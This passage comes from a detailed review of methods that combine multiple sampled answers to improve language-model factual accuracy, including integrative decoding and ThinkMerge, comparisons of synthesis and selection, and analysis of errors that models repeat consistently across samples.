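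| B | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.017 |

Integrative decoding chooses token A, even though B has the higher average probability and leads in two of the three inputs. B loses because its probability in the third input is too low. It would need at least 0.18 there to win. A single low probability matters less with more samples. With the same probabilities, B would win if six inputs gave it 0.59 and one gave it 0.05, but five inputs at 0.59 would not be enough.

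This helps when B starts an invented detail that two samples happen to share and a third contradicts, but it does harm when the third sample is the mistaken one. Suppose that, after "born in" in the Marven biography, the two inputs whose samples contain Aarhus give Aarhus 0.88, Denmark 0.10 and Odense 0.001, while the input whose sample contains Odense gives Odense 0.88, Denmark 0.10 and Aarhus 0.001. Aarhus has the highest average, 0.59, but the product of its probabilities is 0.00077, while Denmark's is 0.001. The new biography therefore reads "born in Denmark", which is true but omits the correct city because of one mistaken sample.

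If the third input gave Aarhus a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.001, Aarhus would easily score highest. The result can therefore depend on very small probabilities and on how closely the model follows the attached sample.

Cheng and colleagues didn't compare multiplying with averaging. Wang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Think in Parallel, Answer as One*, did, though on mathematics. Their method, ThinkMerge, is for models that write out their reasoning before answering. It samples several reasoning traces independently, then produces one shared answer by averaging the copies' logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. For $K$ traces, this gives

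$$\bar{p}(v) \propto \prod_{j=1}^{K} p_j(v)^{1/K}$$

so the highest-ranked token is the same as with integrative decoding's rule. The paper doesn't cite Cheng and colleagues. The table shows accuracy on AIME 2025, a set of competition maths problems.

| Model and number of traces | Majority vote | Averaging logits (product) | Averaging probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 2 | 63.3% | 66.7% | 62.0% |
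| Qwen3-4B, 4 | 68.0% | 72.0% | 65.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, 8 | 68.7% | 70.0% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, 2 | 70.7% | 72.0% | 68.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, 4 | 73.3% | 72.0% | 70.0% |
| Qwen3-14B, 8 | 74.0% | 78.0% | 69.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 2 | 40.7% | 41.3% | 34.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 4 | 47.3% | 46.0% | 32.7% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 8 | 46.7% | 45.3% | 34.0% |

The product did better than the average in all nine comparisons, by 2 to 13 points. ThinkMerge's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 2 to 6 points between runs, so some of the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but the overall pattern probably isn't. It is still unclear whether the product is also better for biographies, where it can replace a precise detail with a vague one.

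### What the merged answers contain

In their main example, Cheng and colleagues ask Qwen2-7B for five achievements of the software engineer David Parnas. Greedy decoding got three of the five wrong, including a "causality criterion" for software design. Integrative decoding with four samples produced five statements that the evaluation marked as correct. The first credits Parnas with "information hiding", the principle of keeping a program module's inner workings hidden from the rest of the program. At least three of the samples mention it. The output omits several false claims that appeared in only one sample.

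The new answer's wording differs from every sample's, which Cheng and colleagues take as a sign that the method combines meanings and not just words. The method can also combine parts of different claims. In one sample, the "Parnas Principle" advocates the separation of concerns, and in another, it means that one person should be able to understand a program. In the merged answer, Parnas advocated separating concerns "to enhance maintainability and understandability". This may be harmless, but neither sample contains that claim.

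Recombination causes a worse error in a second example, about the computer scientist David Waltz. Of 16 samples, several credit him with a "Waltz algorithm" but describe it differently: in one it matches two sets of objects, in another it manages large databases, and in a third it recognises shapes. The merged answer says it is for "efficient string matching", which is false and isn't in any of the samples. The copies agreed enough to start a sentence about the algorithm, and the method then had to finish it. A claim filter could have dropped the whole claim, but integrative decoding always has to choose another token.

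Three of the 16 samples included a statement that there was no widely known person called David Waltz, but the merged answer lists five achievements. The evaluation marked four as true, compared with none of the five from greedy decoding. Two of the four are true of many computer scientists: that he wrote influential research papers, and that he was a respected researcher who held positions at prominent institutions. The large gain in accuracy is therefore less impressive than it seems.

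A third example, about the computer scientist Carroll Morgan, shows how much the merged answer can differ from the result of a vote on claims. Eight of the 16 samples mention work on verifying that programs are correct, which the evaluation treats as true, but the merged answer leaves it out. Only three samples make the false claim that he is connected with the programming language PL/I, yet the merged answer includes it. A filter that kept claims found in at least half of the samples would have kept the first claim and dropped the second.

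The order in which the method chooses tokens probably explains this. The samples introduce program verification in many ways, such as "pioneered", "developed" and "his work on", so support for the claim is split before the word "verification" comes up. The merged answer had also just named another programming language, ALGOL 60, and continued with "He was a key figure in the development of the programming language", which left only the choice of which language to name.

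### Agreement and coherence

Single examples can mislead, so Cheng and colleagues also measured whether the merged answers agree with the samples more than other answers do. They used eight samples for each biography. GPT-4-turbo scored each listed achievement against each sample, giving 1 if the sample supported it, 0 if the sample contradicted it and 0.5 otherwise. The table gives the average scores.

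| Answer | Llama 2 | Llama 3 | Mistral | Qwen2 | Gemma 2 | GLM-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One more random sample | 0.609 | 0.632 | 0.602 | 0.679 | 0.707 | 0.645 |
| Universal self-consistency | 0.605 | 0.652 | 0.606 | 0.676 | 0.724 | 0.664 |
| Best of four other methods | 0.639 | 0.671 | 0.651 | 0.720 | 0.752 | 0.695 |
| Integrative decoding | 0.648 | 0.682 | 0.663 | 0.737 | 0.759 | 0.734 |

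Integrative decoding had the highest score for all six models, so it increases agreement, as the derivation assumes. The increases are modest. For Llama 3, the score rose from 0.632 to 0.682, which means the share of comparisons showing support exceeded the share showing contradiction by 36 percentage points instead of 26. Some of the increase may come from vaguer statements, since more samples will support "wrote influential papers" than a statement that names a particular paper.

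In a coherence test on TruthfulQA, GPT-4-turbo compared the merged answers with greedy ones on language alone. Between 73% and 83% of the pairs were ties. Among the rest, integrative decoding won more often than it lost with four of the six models, won and lost equally often with Llama 3, and lost slightly more often than it won with Mistral.

These answers are only one or two sentences long, though, so they have little room to become incoherent. Cheng and colleagues' published LongFact example, a long profile of the tennis player Maria Sharapova, is less coherent. Much of the material in its paragraphs is repeated in a list, and the number of Grand Slam titles changes from five in the paragraphs to four in the list.

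*Monitoring Decoding* describes integrative decoding as sensitive to the sampling temperature and often incoherent. In its tests on three small models, integrative decoding's accuracy on GSM8K maths problems was 8 to 13 percentage points lower than greedy decoding's. Cheng and colleagues didn't design the method for maths, and it may do poorly there because two samples can solve the same problem by different routes. An answer that follows one route for a few tokens and then the other may make no sense. ThinkMerge avoids this by keeping each sample's reasoning separate and combining only what comes after it. It was more accurate than a majority vote in six of the nine comparisons on AIME.

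### More samples and larger models

Cheng and colleagues tried 1, 4, 8, 12 and 16 samples on the biographies of computer scientists. Accuracy rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of samples, so going from 4 to 8 added about as much as going from 8 to 16. Four samples were enough for a noticeable gain with every model.

Universal self-consistency improved less reliably, and with weaker models it often got worse. Cheng and colleagues found that it tended to choose whichever sample came first in the prompt. Integrative decoding avoids this because each copy contains only one sample, however many there are.

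The steady improvement is a little surprising, since Bouchard and colleagues found that the support score improved little beyond five samples. Extra samples may also make it harder for a single bad one to rule out a token, which could explain the difference. The gains must level off eventually, because more samples don't remove a mistake that the model repeats in all of them, but 16 samples may be too few to show where.

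Cheng and colleagues also tested integrative decoding on Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and on larger Llama 2 and Mistral models. It improved accuracy at every size, generally by more in larger models. In their main tests on six smaller models, Llama 2, the oldest, improved least overall. These results fit the assumption behind the method, since a stronger model should be better at using the attached sample and recognising its errors.

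They also tried drawing the samples at temperatures of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, and with nucleus sampling, which draws only from the most probable tokens that together make up 90% or 95% of the probability. Accuracy improved at every setting. Nucleus sampling did slightly better, but not consistently. This is evidence against the criticism in *Monitoring Decoding*, at least for biographies and temperatures up to 0.7. Higher temperatures, such as the 1.0 that Chen and colleagues used for gpt-3.5-turbo, might give a different result.

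### When more traces make the answer worse

ThinkMerge's results show that combining more predictions can also reduce accuracy. Wang, Du and colleagues applied it to WebSailor, a family of models that search the web over many steps before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GAIA, whose tasks require several steps and tools, and on 200 BrowseComp questions about hard-to-find facts.

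| Test and model | Single run | 2 traces | 4 traces | 8 traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA, 3B | 32.2 | 33.5 | 15.0 | 5.3 |
| GAIA, 7B | 35.5 | 34.0 | 41.3 | 36.9 |
| GAIA, 32B | 46.6 | 48.6 | 51.5 | 50.5 |
| BrowseComp, 3B | 4.7 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| BrowseComp, 7B | 6.3 | 11.0 | 13.6 | 13.1 |
| BrowseComp, 32B | 11.8 | 13.1 | 13.4 | 14.5 |

The two larger models mostly gained, while the smallest collapsed. Wang, Du and colleagues explain that a weak model produces many poor traces, which outweigh the few good ones. This can't be the whole explanation, because choosing one of the eight traces at random should still get about 32% of the GAIA tasks right, and the merged answers got 5%. Merging must therefore have lost correct answers that some traces contained. One possibility is that when the traces lead to different answers, the token with the highest product belongs to none of them.

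More traces didn't reliably help with programming either. On LiveCodeBench, a set of coding problems, Qwen3-8B solved 57.1% on its own, 59.6% with two merged traces and 53.2% with eight. When the method used every trace it drew, two other models did worse with merging than without it at all three settings. A program has to be consistent from start to finish, so combining parts from different plans may harm it more than it would a list of achievements.

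A possible remedy is to give some samples less weight. *MRFD* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that describe images. It has the model respond to several regions of an image separately, then weights each region's predictions by how well its response agrees with the others. Similar weights for text samples would weaken the veto. In the three-input example, token B would win if the third input's weight were cut to a third of the others'. This would help when the outlying sample is wrong, but it would also make it easier for the majority to override a lone sample that is right.

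### Why it needs token probabilities

Universal self-consistency and claim filtering can work with any chatbot because they need only the text of its answers. Integrative decoding needs the model's probabilities at every step and a way to add the chosen token to every copy, including those that would have continued differently.

Anyone running an open-weight model, whose files are free to download, has access to all of this. Cheng and colleagues say the method takes only a few extra lines of code in the standard sampling function of Transformers, a widely used open-source library. ThinkMerge works similarly with vLLM, a program for running models fast.

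Many commercial interfaces return only text, or text with the probabilities of the few most likely tokens. A short list isn't enough, because the product depends on low probabilities as well as high ones. In the three-input example, token B loses because its probability is only 0.05 for the third input. If the interface left B off that input's list, the program would have to guess its probability, and any guess above 0.18 would change the result.

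Even with complete probabilities, an outside user would normally have to send a separate request for each token and each copy. A 500-token answer with 16 samples would take 8,000 requests. The company running the model could do the same work in 500 batched steps, so for closed models the method is mainly practical for the companies that run them.

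## Which method helps most, and what does the answer lose?

Cheng and colleagues ran the main head-to-head test of these methods in the paper that introduced integrative decoding. They tested six open models from 2023 and 2024, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters, on 410 TruthfulQA questions, 128 biographies of computer scientists and 120 LongFact prompts, with GPT-4 as the judge.

The other methods compared were universal self-consistency, fine-grained self-consistency, both versions of self-endorsement, and self-reflection. Self-reflection puts the samples into one prompt and prompts the model to extract the factual information and write a new answer. The table covers Llama 3, which gained the most from integrative decoding on the first two benchmarks, and Llama 2, which gained the least overall. All figures are percentages.

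| Method | TruthfulQA: truthful | Biographies: accurate | LongFact: precision | LongFact: recall@128 | LongFact: F1@128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Llama 3 8B** | | | | | |
| Greedy decoding | 53.4 | 26.6 | 90.0 | 70.7 | 78.8 |
| Universal self-consistency | 56.8 | 27.9 | 89.7 | 71.8 | 79.3 |
| Self-endorsement, selection | 58.0 | 32.8 | 92.5 | 68.0 | 77.7 |
| Self-endorsement, regeneration | 54.4 | 34.5 | 91.8 | 47.7 | 62.0 |
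| Fine-grained self-consistency | 56.5 | 27.9 | 92.5 | 47.3 | 60.2 |
| Self-reflection | 57.8 | 34.0 | 89.4 | 46.1 | 58.6 |
| Integrative decoding | 63.4 | 42.0 | 92.2 | 77.7 | 83.6 |
| **Llama 2 7B** | | | | | |
| Greedy decoding | 50.7 | 16.2 | 88.1 | 75.6 | 80.5 |
| Universal self-consistency | 46.3 | 16.7 | 86.5 | 72.1 | 77.6 |
| Self-endorsement, selection | 50.5 | 15.0 | 88.2 | 74.7 | 81.1 |
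| Self-endorsement, regeneration | 45.4 | 16.4 | 85.2 | 54.5 | 64.8 |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | 52.4 | 16.4 | 88.0 | 64.0 | 72.6 |
| Self-reflection | 53.9 | 16.6 | 86.8 | 58.2 | 67.6 |
| Integrative decoding | 55.9 | 17.3 | 89.0 | 77.5 | 82.1 |

(The paper's main table gives self-reflection's F1 for Llama 2 as 55.0, but that is the figure for a recall target of 178. The appendix has 67.6.)

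Integrative decoding improved truthfulness, biographical accuracy and F1@128 for all six models. Truthfulness rose by 3.7 to 10.0 points, accuracy by 1.1 to 15.4 points, and F1@128 by 1.6 to 8.5 points. Llama 3 had the largest gains in truthfulness and accuracy, and Gemma 2 had the largest in F1@128. Counting one main score per benchmark, integrative decoding came first in 16 of the 18 combinations of model and benchmark. The answers were still far from reliable. Llama 3's highest biographical accuracy was 42%, so more than half of the achievements it listed were wrong.

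Universal self-consistency had mixed results. On TruthfulQA, it raised truthfulness by 1.7 to 3.4 points for five of the models but lowered it by 4.4 points for Llama 2. On biographies, it raised Gemma 2's score by 5.0 points and changed the other models' scores by 1.3 points or less. On LongFact, its F1 ranged from 2.9 points below greedy decoding to 1.7 points above.

### What the rewritten answers leave out

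On LongFact, the three methods that prompt a model to write a new answer (self-reflection, fine-grained self-consistency and regeneration from endorsed facts) lowered recall in 17 of 18 cases, by 3 to 26 points. The largest drop was from 62.7% to 36.8%, for self-reflection with GLM-4. The selection version of self-endorsement, which returns a sample unchanged, never lowered recall by more than 2.7 points.

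Fine-grained self-consistency ties for the highest LongFact precision in the Llama 3 results, at 92.5%, but precision doesn't show how much an answer leaves out. Multiplying recall by the target of 128 gives a rough count of the true claims in an average answer, and dividing that count by precision gives the total number of claims.

| Llama 3 on LongFact | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|
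| Greedy decoding | about 90 | about 10 |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | about 61 | about 5 |
| Integrative decoding | about 99 | about 8 |

Fine-grained self-consistency removed about five false claims, but also about 30 true ones. By precision alone, it looks slightly better than integrative decoding, which removed fewer false claims but added about nine true ones.

The measured loss depends on the recall target. For GLM-4, self-reflection's loss was 33 points with a target of 96 claims and 19 points with a target of 178. The self-reflection answers still contained about 47 true claims on average, which might be enough for a reader who wanted 40 facts.

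These losses probably come mostly from condensing. A model given several long profiles and told to extract what is reliable will tend to summarize them. Regeneration lost little on the biographies that Wang, Song and colleagues tested, but those had only 17 to 20 facts to begin with, compared with about 100 on LongFact.

### How fair was the test?

The methods used different numbers of samples on LongFact. Integrative decoding combined 16, self-endorsement used ten, fine-grained self-consistency five, and universal self-consistency and self-reflection four each. Cheng and colleagues chose four because more long answers in one prompt would have exceeded many of the models' context limits. That is a real drawback of those two methods on those models, but it also means the methods used different amounts of computation. Integrative decoding's precision on LongFact rose with more samples, so the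 extra samples probably account for part of its lead.

The other methods' losses of recall are more likely due to their instructions than to the number of samples, since regeneration lost 13 to 23 points even with ten samples. Integrative decoding's prompt asks for more details, while the rewriting methods' prompts ask for extraction.

The comparison was more even on the two shorter benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues used separate validation questions to choose the best number of samples, up to 16, for most of the methods. For self-endorsement, however, they kept ten samples and a threshold of 0.8, which had been best for Wang, Song and colleagues' 70-billion-parameter model but not for their 7-billion-parameter one. All six models in this test had close to 7 billion parameters.

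Cheng and colleagues also built the baselines themselves. This is normal in the field, but researchers usually know how to get the best from their own method and may spend less effort on the others. The self-reflection baseline adapts Self-Refine, a method that improves an answer through rounds of feedback, so its poor results are weak evidence about the original. They also left out Atomic Self-Consistency and the uncertainty-aware decoding of Jiang and colleagues.

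Another weakness is that the LongFact precision figures may be too generous, because GPT-4 judged those claims without reference material. It had reference answers for TruthfulQA and Wikipedia extracts for the biographies. If GPT-4 would generate a false claim itself, it will probably mark that claim as true, and widespread misconceptions are also the errors most likely to survive agreement among samples.

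Three students checked Llama 3's answers to 128 TruthfulQA questions. They marked 84 of integrative decoding's answers as truthful, compared with 82 for self-reflection and 71 to 78 for the other methods. The paper calls integrative decoding significantly better than all the others, but a lead of two answers over self-reflection could easily be due to chance. The students agreed with the automatic judge on 91% to 95% of the answers.

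### A second test gives a different ranking

*Monitoring Decoding* reran four of these methods, with four samples each, on Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 2B. The factual tests were TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, a set of questions people typed into Google. Each cell in the table lists the change from greedy decoding, in percentage points, for Llama 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, in that order.

| Method | TruthfulQA: truthful | TriviaQA: correct | NQ-Open: correct |
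|---|---|---|---|
| Universal self-consistency | +1.2, −0.7, −4.9 | +2.0, +1.3, +0.5 | +2.0, −2.6, +0.9 |
| Fine-grained self-consistency | +1.3, +2.9, +3.5 | −1.5, +1.8, +0.8 | −3.1, −0.9, +1.0 |
| Self-reflection | +0.7, +1.2, −3.4 | −10.2, +0.3, +2.3 | +0.7, −2.7, +5.0 |
| Integrative decoding | +2.7, −1.7, +1.0 | −5.5, +4.6, −12.3 | −3.5, −1.1, −4.0 |

(These changes are differences between the published scores, because some of the changes printed in the paper are wrong. For instance, it shows integrative decoding's loss of 5.5 points on TriviaQA as a gain.)

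Integrative decoding beat greedy decoding in three of nine cases, while each of the other methods did so in six. With Llama 3 on TruthfulQA, integrative decoding lost 1.7 points, whereas Cheng and colleagues had reported a 10-point gain.

Several differences could explain this. One is the smaller number of samples, although Cheng and colleagues found that four were enough for a noticeable gain on biographies. The judge and its instructions also differed, and even greedy decoding with Llama 3 scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA instead of 53.4%. TriviaQA and NQ-Open count an answer as correct only if it contains the expected name or phrase. Integrative decoding can replace a precise detail with a vaguer one, such as "Aarhus" with "Denmark", and the vaguer answer would get no credit.

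This rerun was independent of integrative decoding's inventors, but it wasn't neutral. In both papers, the authors' own method performed best. The method in *Monitoring Decoding* also uses a second model with 27 to 70 billion parameters, so comparing it with methods that use only the small model isn't fair.

Integrative decoding's advantage on short answers is therefore doubtful. *Monitoring Decoding* didn't test long answers, so it neither supports nor contradicts the LongFact results.

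### Is it better to write a new answer or pick one?

In the two tests above, prompts and sample counts differed along with the method, which makes the methods hard to compare. Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026) compared synthesis and selection more directly in *Compute as Teacher*. Their main aim was to train models on answers merged from their own samples, but they also tested the merging without any training. They drew eight samples from each of three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. In the synthesis version, the same model read all eight and wrote a new answer. In the selection versions, either the model picked the best sample or a program picked one using the model's probabilities.

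Synthesis beat every selection method on HealthBench, a set of healthcare conversations graded with checklists written by physicians. On MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, it matched or beat them. Qwen 3 4B solved 85% of the problems with synthesis and 81% with majority voting. When the model wrote its new answer from a single sample, its score rose only from 79% to 80%, so most of the improvement came from having several samples to compare.

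Synthesis gave a different answer from the majority vote on 5% to 7% of the maths problems, and in those cases it was right more than 80% of the time. On about 1% of the problems, it was right even though all eight samples were wrong, which no selector could achieve. The gains over selection were smaller with Llama 3.1 8B, the oldest of the three models, possibly because it was worse at reconciling the samples.

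HealthBench's checklists measure whether an answer covers the right points, not its factual precision, so an answer that pools the points from eight samples has an advantage. The broader coverage is useful to a patient, but a higher score doesn't show that the pooled answer contains fewer false statements.

Other researchers doubt that models combine much. Toshniwal, Ficek and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N*, chose to study selection partly because earlier work had found that synthesised answers often copy one of the inputs. In that earlier work, *Learning to Reason Across Parallel Samples for LLM Reasoning*, Qi, Ye and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model to read five solutions to a maths problem and give a final answer. The model answered 93.3% of GSM8K problems correctly. For 87.7% of all the problems, it did so by copying an answer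 that was already among the five. Most of the remaining correct answers were also in the samples, but a program had failed to extract them because of their format.

This is weak evidence about biographies. Qi and colleagues had told the model to identify one correct answer among the candidates, so they were asking it to copy. A maths problem also has only one correct result, so there is nothing to combine once a sample contains it. On TruthfulQA, their trained model did only slightly better than a majority vote.

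Toshniwal and colleagues showed that training can make a model much better at selection. They gave a 1.7-billion-parameter model eight solutions to each problem from a 2024 maths competition. Without training, the model chose a correct solution 49% of the time, only a little better than the 45% for a random choice. After training, it did so 65% of the time, close to the 70% a perfect selector would have achieved. The researchers argue that selection can be as successful as synthesis, but they tested only maths and code and didn't run a synthesis method for comparison.

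The type of task seems to explain much of the disagreement. *Agentic Aggregation for Parallel Scaling of Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared the two approaches for models that search and use tools over many steps. Synthesis did much better on open-ended research reports, where each attempt had different strengths. The gap was smaller on searches for a specific fact, because most attempts were clearly right or wrong. A biography is more like the research report, because true and false claims are scattered across the samples.

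One result points strongly the other way. Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026), in *When Agents Disagree*, had several different models answer 42 tasks and compared the results with answers from a single Claude Opus model. When judge models picked the best answer, their pick had a win rate of 81% against the single model. When a model blended the answers into one, the win rate was 18%, and the judges didn't prefer the blended answer on any task.

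The size of that gap is unreliable because judging affected both which answer was chosen and how it scored. Independent judges confirmed the direction, but the win rates shrank by more than half. The judges also compared overall quality instead of checking facts. All 756 of their verdicts on three answers from the same model were ties. Such a judge might also call a tie between two biographies that differ only in a birth year, even though only one has the right year. The result still suggests that blending can make an answer worse, especially when some of the blended answers come from weaker models.

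### The details that only one answer contains

The most common loss is true details that appear in only a few samples, because voting handles them the same way as guesses. A model that rewrites the samples doesn't have to count votes, but it can still give less weight to a point that appears once than to one that appears in every sample.

*An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of this material remains in a merged answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5 each answered 100 research questions from memory. Grok 4.6 then organised the three answers to each question into detailed notes, and a separate call to Grok wrote a final answer from the notes. In a simpler version, Grok merged the answers in one step. A judge model checked every answer against a list of criteria for what it should contain, 3,519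 in total. The table groups these criteria by how many of the three original answers met them.

| Original answers that met the criterion | Number of criteria | Still met after merging with notes | Still met after merging in one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1,585 | 99.1% | 97.4% |
| Two | 582 | 85.7% | 79.6% |
| One | 419 | 51.1% | 43.7% |
| None | 933 | 2.3% | 2.4% |

Merging with notes lost 302 criteria that at least one original answer had met, and 205 of those had been met by only one. Grok lost these despite instructions to keep useful points found in only one answer and a warning that agreement doesn't establish truth. A filter requiring support from two of the three answers would have lost even more, dropping nearly all the content behind the 419 criteria.

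The judge's mistakes may exaggerate the loss. If the judge wrongly credits one answer with meeting a criterion, the merged answer will seem to have lost a point that was never there. Counting only criteria that an answer met in full gave a similar survival rate, 54.9%, for points found in only one answer. The study also used three different models, whereas most agreement methods sample one model repeatedly, so the exact rates may not apply to those methods.

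Some details that appeared in only one answer did survive. For a question about New Zealand's steel market, only GPT-5.6 Sol gave the opening year of a stadium, and the merged answer kept it. Other losses were deliberate. In its notes on a question about insurance for journalists, Grok rejected any ranking of insurers that didn't compare policy wording. The final answer lost points for not ranking them, though leaving out an unsupported ranking may well have been right.

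The merged answers scored 71.0, compared with 70.5 for Claude Opus 5 alone, 64.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 62.7 for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The lead over Claude could be chance. Picking the highest-scoring of the three original answers to each question would have beaten the merged answers by about 1.4 points, but that requires already knowing the scores. It's also unclear whether the notes helped. The one-step version scored 1.9 points lower overall, but 1.7 points higher on the 68 questions where both versions reported the same Grok model label.

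### Do the results apply to newer models?

The rankings from the older tests probably don't carry over to the models of late 2026. Nearly all the direct comparisons of factual accuracy used models from 2023 and 2024 with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Cheng and colleagues tried integrative decoding on larger models, but those also date from 2024 or earlier, and that test covered only biographies.

Newer models reduce two of the rival methods' weaknesses. They can read many long answers in one prompt, so these methods no longer need to stop at four. They should also be better at comparing those answers, which a weak model can do very badly. Qi and colleagues found that when an untrained 3-billion-parameter model made the final choice, average accuracy on maths fell to 28.7%, compared with 45.5% for a single sample. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it was 43.8%. These improvements would narrow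 integrative decoding's lead over methods that only use prompts.

Newer models also have less to gain. Almost three quarters of the achievements in Llama 3's greedy biographies were wrong, compared with fewer than 4% of gpt-5-thinking's claims on the FActScore prompts. The tests aren't directly comparable, but an error rate below 4% can't fall by 15 points. A filter that deletes as many true claims as it did for older models would do more harm than good for most readers.

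The loss of rare details is the result most likely to hold for newer models, because Wu and colleagues observed it in models that were in use in September 2026. However, they had a judge model score the answers with a checklist and didn't check them against outside sources, so their scores can't show whether merging made these models' answers more accurate.

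## What happens when the samples share the same mistake?

Rare true details disappear from a merged answer because few samples mention them. The Linden Medal poses the opposite problem because it is false but appears in all three Marven samples. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call this a self-consistent error, meaning a wrong answer that a model gives every time, even if the wording varies.

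They looked for such errors in short answers to TriviaQA and to SciQ, a set of science questions. Whenever a model's greedy answer was wrong, they drew 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5. They called the error self-consistent if the greedy answer and all 15 samples entailed one another, and inconsistent otherwise.

The tests covered nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. On SciQ, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, while self-consistent errors stayed roughly level or rose slightly. So as models grow, self-consistent errors, which agreement methods can't remove, make up more of the total.

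Tan and colleagues then tested how well four kinds of detector distinguished wrong answers from right ones. The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ and the range across four models and both question sets.

| Detector | Self-consistent errors, Llama on SciQ | Inconsistent errors, Llama on SciQ | Self-consistent errors, range | Inconsistent errors, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.36–0.54 | 0.82–0.92 |
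| Average token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.46–0.63 | 0.65–0.86 |
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.53–0.75 | 0.67–0.85 |
| Classifier trained on the model's internal activity | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.75–0.86 | 0.86–0.96 |

Semantic entropy, the only one of the four detectors that compares samples, had the largest drop in score. Its definition almost guarantees this, because an error that never varies has an entropy of about zero. Such an error ties with correct answers that never vary and looks more certain than correct answers that sometimes do, so the detector can score below 0.5, the score for guessing. The other three detectors also did worse on self-consistent errors.

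The definition is also strict. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, all 15 samples will match it only about 21% of the time, so Tan and colleagues would usually class that error as inconsistent. An entropy score might reflect the occasional different answer, but a majority vote would almost always keep the wrong one. Tan and colleagues' count therefore leaves out many errors that voting misses.

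### Do newer models repeat their mistakes?

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (Meyer, Rossi and colleagues, 2026) tested DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 on 99 TriviaQA questions. Each model answered every question once, then three more times. DeepSeek got nine questions wrong and repeated the same mistake in all three extra answers on four of them. Sonnet got eight wrong and did the same on two. The repeated mistakes included naming the wrong boxer and giving the wrong origin for the ambulance.

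These counts are far too small to give a reliable rate (the 95% confidence interval for four out of nine is about 14% to 79%), but they show that the problem hasn't gone away in recent models.

Agreement was also a weaker signal than asking the model how confident it was. With DeepSeek, the AUROC was 0.77 for agreement and 0.96 for stated confidence. With Sonnet, it was 0.79 and 0.94. However, Bouchard and colleagues found that stated confidence did worse than the support score for claims in long answers. The difference could come from the newer models, the shorter answers or the use of only three extra samples, which allow just four possible agreement scores.

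Meyer and colleagues also checked every apparent error by hand and found that automatic matching had marked seven correct answers as wrong. One reference answer credited the tennis player Jimmy Connors with ten Grand Slam titles, but the model had correctly answered eight. A correct answer that a benchmark marks as wrong looks like a self-consistent error, and better models will repeat it just as reliably. Faulty reference answers could therefore explain some of the errors that didn't shrink with model size in the tests by Tan and colleagues. Their automatic judge disagreed with a human check on only one answer in 300, but it graded answers against the benchmark's references, so it would probably have missed mistakes in those references.

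Larger-scale evidence comes from finance. *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026) tested GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on multiple-choice financial questions, rewording each question or changing its presentation instead of just resampling the answer. Bahuguna (2026) reports in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* that the models got about nine in ten questions right, but 60% of their errors had a consistency score of at least 0.8. In 78% of those cases, the wrong answer was the same in every version.

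### Misconceptions, default answers and guesses

A repeated error may be a misconception that the model learned in training. Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026), in *Rethinking Hallucinations*, give a medical example about a pregnant woman who may have Lyme disease. They shuffled the order of the answer options and asked again. Llama 3 8B Instruct chose tetracycline, a drug with known risks in pregnancy, every time. The base version made the same mistake on the original question but switched between drugs when the order changed. A standard benchmark would count the same error against both models, but repeated questioning would expose only the base model's error.

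They ran this kind of test on 16 models released between 2021 and 2024. The largest model of each family changed its choice on 17% to 23% of the questions in TruthfulQA and on 31% to 61% of those in Med-HALT, a medical test. Most Med-HALT errors looked like guesses, while most TruthfulQA errors were persistent. For instance, Llama 3 8B Instruct was wrong on 61% of the TruthfulQA questions on average but changed its choice on only 17%, so it must have been wrong every time on at least 43%.

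Part of the gap between the two benchmarks may come from a difference in method. For Med-HALT, the researchers shuffled the answer options, but for TruthfulQA they shuffled the worked examples before the question, which probably affects a model less.

Ganesh and colleagues also tested whether four common error-detection scores differed more between right and wrong answers or between stable and unstable ones. Across three benchmarks, average scores differed significantly between stable and unstable answers in 11 of the 12 combinations of score and benchmark, but between right and wrong answers in only six. On TruthfulQA, none of the four scores differed significantly between right and wrong answers.

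*DECK* (Chauhan, 2026) adds a second dimension, the probability that the model assigns to the words of its answer. Together, the two dimensions divide errors into four kinds.

| | Answer changes between samples | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **High token probability** | Drift | Entrenched |
| **Low token probability** | Confabulation | Knotted |

Comparing samples can expose only the two kinds of error in the middle column. Token probabilities could also expose a knotted error, where the model repeatedly gives an answer to which it assigns a low probability. Neither signal can distinguish an entrenched error from a fact.

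Entrenched errors can occur on obscure subjects as well as popular myths. Chauhan tested Llama 3 8B, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash on questions about people and things with few Wikipedia readers, where guesses ought to vary. Confabulation was the largest category, with 38% to 50% of the answers, but 30% of GPT-4o's answers and 31% of Gemini's had the entrenched pattern. These shares include correct answers. Chauhan attributes the pattern to the questions' fixed templates. A model that doesn't know an obscure person's occupation may fall back on a common one, such as "politician", in every sample. Similarly, a model writing biographies might give every little-known botanist a university post.

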